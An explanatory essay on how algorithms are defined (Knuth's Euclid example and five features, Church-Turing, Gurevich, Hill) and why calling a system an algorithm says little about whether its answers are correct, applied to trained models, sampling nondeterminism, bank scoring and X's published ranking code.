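# What an algorithm is, and why the definition does not settle whether one can be trusted

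## What an algorithm is

An algorithm is a finite set of exact, executable steps that turns inputs into outputs. Long division is one, and so is the method a phone uses to sort its contacts alphabetically. The word comes from the name of al-Khwārizmī, a ninth-century Persian textbook author, according to the computer scientist Donald Knuth in his textbook *The Art of Computer Programming* (extract on InformIT). The older English form was "algorism", which meant arithmetic with Arabic numerals, and one American dictionary still listed only that form in 1957. By then, mostly mathematicians used "algorithm", usually for one procedure from Euclid's *Elements*.

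Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, points out that common usage has since extended the word to complex computer systems, including machine-learning models and the decision systems of online platforms, while the older sense is still in use. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a computer's answer. Nobody has reason to doubt Euclid's procedure, because there is a proof that it works. A bank that tells an applicant "the algorithm" turned her down is using the same word, but how much of that confidence should extend to the bank's system is an open question. The answer depends on what the definition of an algorithm includes and leaves out.

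### Euclid's algorithm

The greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers is the largest whole number that divides both of them exactly. It is what one needs to reduce a fraction to its lowest terms. Knuth's version of the procedure, which he labels Algorithm E, starts from two positive integers m and n and has three steps:

- E1. Divide m by n and call the remainder r.
- E2. If r is 0, stop. The answer is n.
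- E3. Otherwise put the value of n in place of m, then the value of r in place of n, and go back to E1.

Knuth insists that readers work an algorithm through with pencil and paper, and his own example is 119 and 544.

| Pass | m | n | Remainder r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 544 | 119 |
| 2 | 544 | 119 | 68 |
| 3 | 119 | 68 | 51 |
| 4 | 68 | 51 | 17 |
| 5 | 51 | 17 | 0 |

The first pass only swaps the two numbers, because 544 goes into 119 zero times. On the fifth pass the remainder is 0, so the procedure stops with the answer 17. The fraction 119/544 therefore reduces to 7/32.

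Knuth gives a short proof that 17 is right and that the method would be right for any other pair. After step E1, m = qn + r for some whole number q. If r is 0, then m is a multiple of n, so n is the largest number that divides both. If r is not 0, any number that divides both m and n must also divide m − qn, which is r. Conversely, any number that divides both n and r must divide qn + r, which is m. So the pairs (m, n) and (n, r) have the same common divisors, and therefore the same greatest one. Step E3 replaces the first pair with the second, so the answer does not change.

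The procedure always stops. A remainder is smaller than the divisor, so n shrinks each time the procedure returns to step E1, and a shrinking sequence of positive whole numbers has to end. Knuth notes, however, that the procedure runs step E1 more than a million times for certain enormous inputs.

The proof covers every pair of numbers, not just the one in the worked example. Running the procedure could never check them all, because there are infinitely many.

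### Knuth's five features

Knuth describes an algorithm as a finite list of rules that specify which operations to carry out, and in what order, to solve a particular type of problem. He also requires it to have five features.

The first is finiteness, which means that the procedure must stop after a finite number of steps for every permitted input. Algorithm E does, by the argument just given. Euclid also described a geometrical version that looks for a common measure of two line segments, but it runs for ever if they have none. Knuth calls such a procedure a "computational method" and keeps "algorithm" for those that end. He also concedes that finiteness is too weak a requirement in practice. For example, there is an algorithm that determines whether White can always win at chess, but it would take longer than a human lifetime to run.

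Definiteness, his second feature, means that each step must specify exactly what to do in every case. He remarks that cooking recipes notoriously fail this requirement. "Divide m by n and take the remainder" is not definite for all numbers, because people do not agree on what the remainder is when −8 is divided by −π. Algorithm E is definite only because m and n are positive integers every time the procedure reaches E1. They start out as positive integers, and E3 never sets n to zero, because E2 stops the run when the remainder is zero.

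The next two are input and output. An algorithm has zero or more inputs from specified sets. Algorithm E has two, both positive integers. An algorithm also has one or more outputs, which Knuth describes as quantities with "a specified relation to the inputs". In Algorithm E, the output is the greatest common divisor of the inputs.

The last requirement is effectiveness, which means that the operations must be so basic that a person with pencil and paper could in principle do them exactly and in a finite time. Dividing whole numbers meets this requirement, but dividing two numbers with infinite decimal expansions doesn't, because nobody can finish writing them down. Knuth also gives the example of a step that begins "if 4 is the largest integer n for which" a certain equation in nth powers has a solution in positive integers. The condition is clear and is either true or false, but nobody can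 carry out the step until someone finds a method for determining which.

Knuth acknowledges that this description is informal, then gives a mathematical version. He defines a computational method as four things, (Q, I, Ω, f). Q is the set of all possible states of the computation. I is the set of starting states, one for each input, and Ω is the set of finishing states. The rule f takes each state to the next one and leaves finishing states unchanged. A computation starts from a state in I and applies f repeatedly until the result is in Ω. For Euclid's procedure, the starting states are pairs (m, n), the finishing states are single numbers, and the intermediate states hold the current numbers and a marker for the next step. An algorithm is a computational method that reaches Ω in finitely many steps from every starting state.

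The formal four-part definition lacks two of the five features. One is effectiveness, since, as Knuth himself points out, nothing in the definition stops f from being an operation that no mortal could perform. He shows how to add the necessary restrictions by making every step a simple replacement of letters in a string. The other is the "specified relation", because an output in the formal version is whatever state the procedure ends in.

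### Algorithm, function, program, run

People use "algorithm" loosely for several neighbouring things, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the next.

A mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. The greatest-common-divisor function pairs (119, 544) with 17, however it is computed. Many algorithms can compute the same function. Seiller shows that Euclid's procedure has two textbook forms. One divides and takes the remainder, while the other repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Any program that implements the subtraction form also implements the remainder form, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. A program that implements the remainder form may not implement the subtraction form, because it can find remainders in other ways.

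A program is an algorithm written in a language that a machine can run, and the same algorithm can be written as many different programs. Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, uses the example of mergesort, which sorts a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half in the same way, and merging the results. One program may sort the left half first, another the right half first, and a third both at once, but all of them implement mergesort. The standard proof that mergesort needs at most n log₂ n comparisons for n items does not depend on the order in which the halves are sorted, so it is a proof about the algorithm and applies to all of these programs.

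A run is a single execution of a program on a particular machine with a particular input. A run can fail because of a power cut even when the program has no fault, and a program can contain a typing error that isn't in the algorithm.

### What Church and Turing made precise

In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church and the mathematician Alan Turing each defined exactly which functions a person can calculate by following rules. Church used systems of equations and a notation for functions called the lambda calculus. Turing described an imaginary machine that works on symbols on a tape. The computer scientists Boker and Dershowitz summarize its only actions as reading, writing, testing and moving. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that such machines can compute every function that a person could compute by rule. Because what a person could compute by rule is an informal idea, for a long time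 the main support for the thesis was that very different definitions picked out the same functions. Church's student Stephen Kleene proved part of that equivalence in 1936, and Turing proved other parts in 1937. Seiller finds that their papers coded numbers in slightly different ways, so the printed results do not quite combine into a complete proof, though he does not doubt the conclusion.

None of this defined "algorithm". Turing machines capture which outputs go with which inputs, but Gurevich (2011) argues in *What is an algorithm?* that an algorithm is more than that. His example is checking whether a word reads the same backwards. On a Turing machine with one tape, the time needed grows roughly with the square of the word's length (strictly n²/log n). With two tapes, it grows only in proportion to the length. Both machines can compute the same function, but the one-tape machine cannot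 use the faster method.

Gurevich doubts that a fully general definition is possible, at least for now, because the notion of an algorithm keeps growing. His colleague Andreas Blass compares it to the notion of a number, which grew from whole numbers to include fractions, complex numbers and infinite numbers, and nobody has a definition that covers them all. Algorithms were step-by-step procedures in antiquity, and there are now parallel, interactive, analog and quantum ones too. The prospects are much better for defining the step-by-step kind, for which Gurevich and others have given axioms. Gurevich (2019), in *Unconstrained Church-Turing thesis cannot possibly be true*, reports that these axioms led in 2008 to a proof of the original Church-Turing thesis.

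The rival proposals differ about what sort of object an algorithm is. Gurevich treats an algorithm as a system that moves from state to state. Moschovakis holds that it is a recursive definition, one that refers to itself, as the definition of mergesort does, and that machines only implement it. Seiller (2026) proposes that an algorithm is a finite graph whose arrows are labelled with the names of operations. A separate structure specifies what those operations do to the data, and a program implements the algorithm if it results from replacing each arrow with a small program. Papayannopoulos (2022) argues in *Some Philosophical Remarks on the Current Definitions of Algorithms* that the informal concept itself contains tensions, so any formal definition has to trade one desirable property against another.

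These differences probably matter little for the question of trust. Euclid's procedure is an algorithm on all of these accounts. Another disagreement, which gets less attention, does matter.

### Does an algorithm have to be right?

The logicians of the 1930s spoke of an "effective method". *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, defines this as a finite set of exact instructions that a human being can carry out unaided and that, if carried out without error, will "produce the desired result" in a finite number of steps. The definition therefore requires the method to give the right answer. This suited the logicians, who wanted to know whether a method exists that correctly answers every question of some class.

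Textbooks often drop the condition on the answer. For example, *Some notes*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, uses the definition from J. Glenn Brookshear's introductory textbook, which defines an algorithm as a finite sequence of unambiguous, executable steps that eventually ends when someone follows it.

In *What an Algorithm Is*, the philosopher and computer scientist Robin Hill (2016) defines an algorithm as a "finite, abstract, effective, compound control structure, imperatively given" that accomplishes a stated purpose under stated provisions. This means an organised set of instructions, independent of any one place or machine, that leaves nothing to judgement, together with a goal and some preconditions. For example, binary search finds a name in a list by repeatedly halving the part still to search, and one of its provisions is that the list is already in order. Hill considers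 adding correctness to her list of properties but decides it would be redundant, because the goal already covers it and an algorithm for a task does perform that task. On her view, if something goes wrong, the fault lies in the implementation or in how people applied it.

Knuth warns that the order of the two replacements in step E3 of Euclid's procedure matters. If a programmer reverses them, replacing n with r and then m with the new n, the old value of n is lost and both numbers become r. Run on 119 and 544, the altered procedure gives a remainder of 119 on the first pass and sets both numbers to 119. The second pass gives a remainder of 0, so the procedure returns 119, which is wrong because 119 does not divide 544.

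The altered procedure is an algorithm under some definitions but not others. It always stops, after two passes at most. Each step is exact, and a child could do the arithmetic. It meets Brookshear's definition and Knuth's four-part formal one. But it isn't an effective method for finding greatest common divisors, and it isn't what Hill means by an algorithm for finding them. Whether it meets Knuth's informal definition depends on how one reads "a specified relation to the inputs".

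Calling a system an algorithm is not evidence that its results are right, whether or not the definition requires correctness. Suppose a hospital announces that an algorithm reads its chest X-rays, and a patient wonders whether that is a reason to believe the result. If the definition requires correctness, the hospital is claiming that the system reads X-rays correctly, which is what the patient doubts, and nobody could know that the system is an algorithm without first finding out whether its answers are right. If the definition doesn't require correctness, the system may well be an algorithm, but so is the altered Euclid.

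Hill insists that an algorithm's purpose must come first and cannot be inferred from what the procedure happens to do. Otherwise, any procedure that stops would count as correct, because its task could be defined as whatever it does. The altered procedure, for example, would be a correct algorithm for computing "the remainder of m divided by n, or n itself if there is no remainder".

A specification states which output is right for each permitted input. Algorithm E's specification is that for any two positive integers, the output is the largest integer that divides both. A procedure is correct if it gives the specified output for every permitted input, so the word "correct" has no meaning without a specification. *Computational Intention*, an essay on how specifications, programs and machines relate, argues that the specification governs the program, so when the two disagree, the program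 needs fixing. Hill concedes that in practice, developers under pressure often change the specification instead. Philosophers have not settled whether a program's purpose is part of the program. Rapaport, commenting on a book by Raymond Turner, asks whether a program must include some expression of its goal, if only as a comment that the machine skips, or whether it can be considered apart from any purpose.

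### The reply from exactness

Exact steps do not guarantee right answers, but unlike a hunch, they can be checked. Two people who follow Algorithm E should get the same result, and if they don't, they can compare their work line by line to find the mistake. Knuth's proof was possible only because each step does one fixed thing, no matter who reads it.

This is true, but checking also requires a specification, which exact steps do not supply. The altered version of Euclid's algorithm is as exact as the original, and only someone who knows that the goal was to find the greatest common divisor can tell which one is broken. Checking also requires an insight about the problem. The proof works because the common divisors stay the same from one pass to the next, and steps E1 to E3 do not state this.

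There is also no general method for checking whether an algorithm is correct. The page *What Is Algorithm?* on the mathematics site Cut the Knot mentions the halting problem, which is to find an algorithm that predicts whether any given program will ever stop. Mathematicians have known since Turing's work of 1936 that no such algorithm exists. A universal test for correctness would provide one. For any program P, we can write a procedure that runs P to its end, discards the result, and then carries out Algorithm E. This procedure is correct for greatest common divisors if and only if P stops, so testing its correctness would reveal whether P stops.

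The result does not stop people from proving particular procedures correct, which they do all the time, but it does make "checkable" a weaker word than it sounds. Some exact procedures can be proved correct in a paragraph, while for others nobody has found a proof, and even proven programs have failed in use. A successful check gives grounds for relying on a procedure's answers. Exactness makes the check possible but does not provide those grounds by itself.

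### Reliability, trust and trained models

Reliability is how often a system gives right results over a stated range of uses. The term is useful because few of the systems people rely on come with a proof. The altered Euclid is right for 63 of the hundred pairs in which both numbers lie between 1 and 10. Among these, it is right for all ten pairs whose second number is 2, but for only three of the ten whose second number is 7. The procedure is the same in each case, so a reliability figure means very little without its range.

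A system is trustworthy if it is reliable enough for a stated use. How reliable it must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so a film recommendation can acceptably be wrong far more often than a drug dose. Trust is a person's readiness to rely on the output, and it is sometimes too high or too low for how trustworthy the system is.

A third question, easily confused with the other two, is whether the person has good grounds for relying on the procedure. Someone who had tried Algorithm E on three pairs of numbers, and had never seen a proof, would have little reason to rely on it, even though it is correct. Someone who tried the altered version on (6, 4), (9, 3) and (10, 5) would have the same evidence, three right answers out of three, for a broken procedure.

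Grounds for trust are harder to find in machine learning, because nobody writes down the steps that lead from a particular input to its answer. Programmers write a training procedure, which is itself an algorithm. It adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples, called training data. The trained model is the function from inputs to outputs that the final weights define. A newspaper that calls such a model "an algorithm" is using the word in the wider sense. Knuth could prove Algorithm E correct because one can calculate with its specification, "the largest integer that divides both". The specification for a model that reads X-rays would have to state, for every possible image, whether the patient has the disease, and nobody can write that down as a condition on pixels.

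## Which parts of a machine-learning system are algorithms

People who talk about "the algorithm" in a machine-learning system may mean any of four things. A customer-service chatbot contains all of them.

| Object | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | Examples, starting weights, settings | A computer changes the weights a little at a time | The final weights |
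| Trained model | One case, such as the text so far | Multiplications and additions that use the final weights | Numbers, such as a probability for each possible next word |
| Output procedure | Those probabilities and usually a random number | A program picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again | A finished text |
| System in use | A customer's question, plus any rules, records and tools that apply | The model and output procedure run, and filters, thresholds and people act on the result | An answer, a refusal or a decision |

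Knuth's five features (finiteness, definiteness, input, output and effectiveness) fit most of this table surprisingly well. The system in use is the awkward case.

### The training procedure

The smallest possible model has one weight, w, and multiplies its input x by w. Suppose there is one training example, in which x is 2 and the right output y is 6. Training starts with w at 0 and repeats one rule:

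w ← w + 0.1(y − wx)x

The part in brackets is the error, meaning how far the model's output falls short of 6. The rule moves w in the direction that reduces the error, and the 0.1 keeps each move small.

| Update | w before | Output wx | Error y − wx | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 3.84 | 2.16 | 2.352 |
| 4 | 2.352 | 4.704 | 1.296 | 2.6112 |

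With these numbers the rule simplifies to w ← 0.6w + 1.2, so each update shrinks the distance between w and 3 to 60% of its previous size. The weight approaches 3, the only weight that turns 2 into 6. The programmer wrote the rule and supplied the example, but nobody wrote the 3. A real training run works in much the same way, but it adjusts up to billions of weights together and uses a great many examples.

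This procedure is an algorithm if its stopping rule guarantees that it ends. It has inputs (the example, the starting weight and the 0.1) and an output (the final weight), and each step is exact and can be done by anyone on paper. But w keeps getting closer to 3 without reaching it, so "repeat until the error is zero" would never end in exact arithmetic, and Knuth would call that version a computational method. Programmers avoid this by fixing the number of updates in advance or by accepting a small error. If the instruction is to stop once the error is below 0.01, the procedure ends after 13 updates with w at about 2.996.

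So the training procedure qualifies as an algorithm, but that doesn't mean it works. With 0.5 in place of 0.1, w alternates between 0 and 6. A version that stops after 100 updates still meets Knuth's formal definition, but it returns 0, the value it started with.

### Running the trained model

Strictly speaking, the trained model is a function, and the algorithm is the procedure that computes it. In the one-weight case, that procedure is a single multiplication. A neural network, the usual kind of large model, arranges its numbers in layers. To get each number in the next layer, the computer multiplies the numbers in the current layer by weights, adds the results, and usually applies a fixed operation such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The network has finitely many layers and weights, so one pass through it is a finite, exact list of simple operations.

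A person with pencil and paper could in principle do all of these calculations. A language model with eight billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs very roughly eight billion multiplications to process one word. At one per second, without stopping, that would take about 250 years. Like Knuth's chess algorithm, the procedure is finite but would take far too long to carry out by hand.

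The weights can be counted as part of this algorithm's input or as part of its procedure, and the choice affects what a proof about it would be worth. If they are input, the tiny model's procedure is "take two numbers and multiply them", and its specification is simply multiplication. A programmer can prove that procedure correct, and the same is true of the general-purpose code that runs large networks. If the weights are part of the procedure, it becomes "take a number and multiply it by 3", and whether that is correct depends entirely on what the answer is for.

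Suppose someone gives the model the input 5 and it returns 15. If x is a number of coffees and y is the bill in euros, 15 is presumably right. If x is a boy's age and y is his sister's, the training example means that she was 6 when he was 2, so the right answer is 9 when he is 5. The model multiplies correctly in both cases, but the single training example does not specify the task.

This gap is often the reason for using machine learning. To build a model that reads chest X-rays, for example, a team trains it on images that doctors have already labelled. Chess is one exception. Its rules define exactly what counts as a win, but people still train models to play it because they don't know a practical procedure for choosing the best move. For tasks such as recognising a disease or ranking job applicants, though, the labelled examples usually stand in for a specification that nobody has.

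### Picking the words

A language model produces a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A separate procedure picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special end marker or when the text reaches a length limit. The limit ensures finiteness, because the procedure might otherwise never pick the end marker.

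Most chatbots pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the more likely tokens. If the model gives token i a score sᵢ, then at temperature T the probability of picking it is proportional to e^(sᵢ/T). If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, by convention, the procedure always picks the most likely token.

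The instruction "pick a token at random" can be definite in practice, even though two people who follow it exactly can get different results. Computers rarely use true randomness. They run an ordinary algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of numbers that looks random. If the seed counts as an input, every step is definite.

Setting a chatbot's temperature to 0 does not make its output repeatable, even though no random choice is left.

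### Same prompt, different text

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had given Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, in the sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

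The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. When two tokens are almost tied, a small difference like this can decide which one the model chooses. Every later token depends on that choice, so the texts diverge.

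Thinking Machines Lab argues that a popular explanation for why the order changes between requests is mostly wrong for running language models. According to that explanation, graphics chips do many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish. The lab's researchers point out that repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same digits every time, and that a typical run of a language model doesn't use the operations whose order depends on which calculation finishes first.

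The texts differ because the server processes several people's requests together in a batch to save time, and the number in the batch depends on how busy the server is. The routines that do the arithmetic split up long sums differently for small and large batches, because that is the fastest way to keep the whole chip in use. So the order of additions for the same prompt can change with how busy the server is. When the researchers substituted routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

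This repair slows the software down. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the faster of the two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster implementation that has an average slowdown of about 34%. This implementation also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes the output repeatable even when the temperature is above zero.

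The original procedure was definite for the server as a whole, which returned exactly the same outputs when given exactly the same collection of requests, but not for an individual user, because the answer also depended on other people's requests, which the user could neither see nor control. Whether a language model counts as a definite procedure therefore depends on what one counts as its input.

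This repeatability does little to show that the system can be trusted. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so both continuations were true, and the repaired software would have repeated a false birthplace 1,000 times just as consistently. Like exact steps, repeatability makes a system easier to check. An investigator who wants to know why a chatbot gave somebody dangerous advice is in a much better position if she can make it give the same advice again.

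### The system in use

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a score of 0.58, and the bank refuses anyone below 0.60. Somebody at the bank chose that cutoff. Somebody also decided which records to feed the model and whether a loan officer may overrule the result. The outcome for the applicant depends on these decisions as well as on the model's score.

If the officer may use her judgement, the system fails definiteness, since "approve if it seems reasonable" doesn't specify exactly what to do in every case. If no person is involved, the software that handles each application may well be an algorithm, as long as its input includes everything it uses, such as the applicant's credit record and today's threshold. Finiteness applies to each application separately, because the bank wants the service as a whole to run indefinitely.

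A system can also change while keeping its name. The bank may move the threshold or add a fraud filter without changing the model's weights. An earlier audit would still be accurate about the model, but the system would now refuse some of the people it used to approve.

### Who means what by "the algorithm"

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually use "algorithm" to mean the training procedure. Lum and Chowdhury (2021), in *What is an "algorithm"? It depends whom you ask*, explain that in these fields the algorithm is the set of instructions for learning from data, and the model is what is learned. In this sense, the bank's algorithm had probably finished running before the applicant filled in a form.

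Other writers count two algorithms. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) describes a "trainer" that uses past data to produce a "screener", which takes in facts about a person and returns a prediction. The trainer is the training procedure, and the screener is the trained model as it runs. Both are algorithms in the strict sense.

In *Playing with the Data*, Lehr and Ohm (2017) divide the work of machine learning into eight steps: defining the problem, collecting data, cleaning it, reviewing summary statistics, partitioning the data, selecting a model, training it and deploying it. They call the first seven steps "playing with the data" and the last "the running model". Training is only one of the seven, and many of the others consist of people making choices, so the workflow as a whole isn't an algorithm. Lehr and Ohm complain that legal scholars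 had written almost entirely about the running model, as if it had appeared fully formed. To spot this, they suggest a "subject test", which looks at the nouns an author makes responsible for decisions. If these are always "the system" or "the algorithm" and never a programmer or data scientist, the author has probably overlooked the people involved.

"Algorithm" is also used even more loosely. Hisham (2021), in *The algorithm did it!*, quotes the statistician Kareem Carr, who found the word used in at least four ways: for the description of a model, the process of fitting it to data, the software that does the fitting, and the output of that software. Journalists tend to mean the system in use. Paul Ceruzzi, a historian of computing, complained on a mailing list (SIGCIS, *How Social Media's Giant Algorithm Shapes our Feeds*) that the Washington Post had used the word for Facebook's system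 for positioning posts, which sounded to him like a complex piece of software and nothing like what Knuth had defined.

Many social scientists go further and study an "algorithmic system" that includes the people and organisations around the software. Their reason, according to Culture Digitally's draft essay *Algorithm* (2014), is that people worry about the insertion of procedure into human knowledge and social life more than about the algorithm itself.

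Lawmakers often avoid the word "algorithm" in their definitions. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would regulate an "automated decisionmaking system", which it defines as any computational process that makes a decision affecting consumers or helps a person make one. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. This distinction determines who has to comply with the Act, but systems of either kind may be reliable or useless.

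### Should the word cover the whole system?

The best-known objection to the wide use comes from Hill, whose definition of an algorithm appeared earlier. *Misnomer and Malgorithm*, Hill's 2021 post for the Association for Computing Machinery, separates two words that sound the same. The "i-algorithm" (i for "imperative structure") is the computer scientist's exact procedure. The "j-algorithm" (j for "judge") is the mysterious agent in the news that assesses loan applications and parole requests, often badly. It consists of an i-algorithm, data or a decision tree, and everything else in the product.

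She worries that people who merge the two will trust algorithms either too little or too much. Some will stop believing that any mechanical procedure can be trusted, even a sound one doing the job it was made for. Others will expect an algorithm to develop good judgement if it gets more data or more rules, and will rely on it where they ought to ask an expert. The confusion also gives an excuse to the people who built, sold and chose the system. She also thinks the fuss about technology hides an older problem, since firms of middle-class white men hired more middle-class white men long before they had hiring software.

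Rebelsky, a computer science teacher, makes a related complaint in *Watching terms lose their meaning*. He was surprised to hear that algorithms could be biased, because he teaches his students that algorithms are unambiguous instructions that end, and most of the ones they study come with a proof of correctness.

Defenders of the wide use reply that hardly anybody outside computer science needs to discuss algorithms in the narrow sense. A refused applicant, for example, is unlikely to be objecting to the matrix multiplication. According to Social Science Space (2018), the anthropologist Nick Seaver argues that the word no longer belongs to computer science alone. His interviews at technology companies offer some support, because even the coders there felt distant from "the algorithm", partly because each of them worked on a small piece of something much larger. It seems odd to insist that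 the public identify which part of a system is the algorithm if its engineers can't.

The narrow use of "algorithm" can also supply an excuse. A company that says its algorithm is neutral may be telling the truth about the arithmetic while its customers think the claim is about the decisions. Hill would object to that too, since she holds people responsible for the data, the ranking and the deployment. But she also calls the i-algorithm "as innocent of prejudice as your can opener", which is true only if the weights count as data. The procedure is then just "multiply these numbers by those", and nothing in it could be unfair. If the weights are part of the procedure, running a trained model still meets the strict definition, because it is exact, finite and mechanical, but the procedure itself may give women lower scores than equally qualified men.

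It is probably not worth arguing over which use of "algorithm" is correct. The confusion does harm when people treat evidence about one part of a system as evidence about another, for instance when a company offers its source code as proof that its decisions are fair.

### What X published as its algorithm

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, since renamed X, published what it called its recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses posts for each user's "For You" feed. Twitter said in its announcement that it had aimed for the highest possible degree of transparency. It also said it had withheld the code for recommending ads, any code that might compromise safety or privacy, the training data and the model weights.

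Those omissions removed most of what people wanted to know. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explained that models learn how to rank posts from records of users' past behavior, so the code does not specify it. Without the models or the records, no outsider could work out why a particular post had reached a particular person. Twitter had published code for training such models and suggested trying it on simulated data, which Narayanan thought useful mainly for engineers. A former Twitter executive told Fortune (2023) that opening the algorithm would require opening the training set, which the company could not do.

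Narayanan considered a formula the most valuable thing Twitter published, and even that wasn't in the code. Twitter stored the formula's numbers separately because staff changed them often, so it had to publish them separately too. The notes to X's release of 15 May 2026 give the current version in general form (X, 2026). A model predicts the probability that a user will take each of 15 actions on seeing a post, such as liking, replying to or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a number and adds up the results. X calls these numbers weights, but they are separate from the weights inside the model, so "multipliers" is a clearer name here.

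Much depends on the multipliers. In an invented example, they are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a report.

| Post | Chance of like | Chance of reply | Chance of report | Score | Score if a reply counts 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Post B ranks higher at first. If the company doubles the multiplier for replies, post A overtakes it, even though nobody has changed the code or retrained the model.

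Narayanan notes that the published 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but warns against concluding that those posts reached two to four times as many people. Reach also depends on how users respond to what they see, which affects what the system shows them next. This feedback loop is part of the system in use but is not in any code repository.

X has since published much more. In January 2026 Elon Musk promised, in a post that PPC Land reproduces, to release all the code that determines which posts and ads people see, and to repeat the release every four weeks. The May release included a small pre-trained model that outsiders could run. By then X said it had removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb from the ranking, and that a model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, did most of the ranking. This makes the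 code simpler to read, but more of the ranking now depends on learned weights, which can't be understood by reading the code.

X released more of its code on 13 August. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the published code grew to between 10 and 15 times its previous size and now included the multipliers. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, to avoid helping spammers evade them. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) adds that outside researchers had trained and run the scoring system before the release. This is better evidence than Twitter offered in 2023, because it shows that the training code works for people outside the company. But the model they trained is not the one that ranks posts for X's users,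 and neither article lists the weights of X's own model, or the user histories behind them, among what X released.

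## The comparison with a recipe

People often compare algorithms to recipes, because nearly everybody has followed one. A recipe lists steps in order, and a stranger can carry them out without knowing why they work. The comparison also separates things that are easy to confuse. The recipe corresponds to a program, the cooking to a run, and the dish to the output, so a burnt dish doesn't prove that the recipe is wrong. In these terms, X published much of its recipe for ranking posts but withheld some of the ingredients.

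But people decide whether to trust food by reading the ingredients or trying a spoonful, and anyone who thinks of an algorithm as a recipe is likely to judge the algorithm the same way.

### Knuth's dash of salt

In the extract on InformIT, Knuth compares an algorithm to a recipe by checking the recipe against his list of an algorithm's features. A recipe has input, such as eggs and flour, and output, such as a TV dinner. It presumably has finiteness too, but it lacks definiteness. "Add a dash of salt" leaves the amount open, since a dash is anything under an eighth of a teaspoon, and it doesn't specify whether the salt goes on top or at the side. Knuth accepts that "toss lightly until mixture is crumbly" is a perfectly good instruction for a trained chef, but a computer needs more precise instructions.

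So definiteness depends partly on who is following the steps. Rapaport's summary of the usual definitions, in *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (2015), requires each instruction to be unambiguous for a particular executor, who must know how to do it and what to do next. A pastry factory can replace "until crumbly" with a mixing speed and a time, which may make its recipe as definite as anything in Knuth's book, but home cooks rarely want that. Rapaport thinks calling a recipe an algorithm should be more controversial than it is, and cites the philosopher Beth Preston's work on how cooks improvise.

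Others think the connection is closer than Knuth allowed. McCarty (2020), in *recipes and algorithms*, quotes Warren Sack's book *The Software Arts*, which places algorithms in a long tradition of practical writing that includes guild regulations, how-to books and cookbooks. Sack complains that Knuth saw the link but didn't pursue it with any rigor. Knuth did say that he had barely resisted calling his book "The Programmer's Cookbook". Sack's claim is about where algorithms come from, so it can be true even if most cookbooks are too vague for a machine.

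Knuth's comparison of an algorithm with a recipe leaves out effectiveness, one of his five features of an algorithm. Effectiveness requires each step to be basic enough that a person could, in principle, do it exactly with pencil and paper, and whisking an egg isn't such a step. This difference matters more than the vagueness of an instruction like "add a dash of salt".

### Hollandaise sauce

A recipe for hollandaise sauce can give every quantity in grams, every temperature in degrees and every time in seconds, and still fail. Hollandaise is an emulsion, with tiny drops of butter suspended in egg yolk and water. If the mixture gets too hot, the egg sets into lumps. The recipe relies on these facts about eggs and heat, and writing the steps precisely doesn't change them.

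The philosopher Carol Cleland based an argument on recipes and other everyday procedures in 1993, and returned to the subject in *Recipes, Algorithms, and Programs* (2001). She calls these "mundane procedures" and considers one effective if following it always leads to a certain kind of outcome. In *Cleland on Church's Thesis and the Limits of Computation*, Peterson and Lepage give their own example of what follows from this definition. Instructions for making a fire would not be effective under water, even with the same wording. A Turing machine, by contrast, is abstract and has no effects in the physical world. Cleland infers that no Turing machine is effective for making hollandaise, and that the Church-Turing thesis is therefore false if it is extended to every effective procedure.

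She also used physical processes to cast doubt on the thesis in its usual form, which is about calculating functions. Imagine an object moving through continuous space at a constant speed of one unit of distance per unit of time. Its motion pairs each moment with a place. If the times and places stand for real numbers, Cleland argues, the object computes the function f(x) = x for all of them. No Turing machine can do this, because it can't finish reading a number with an infinite decimal expansion.

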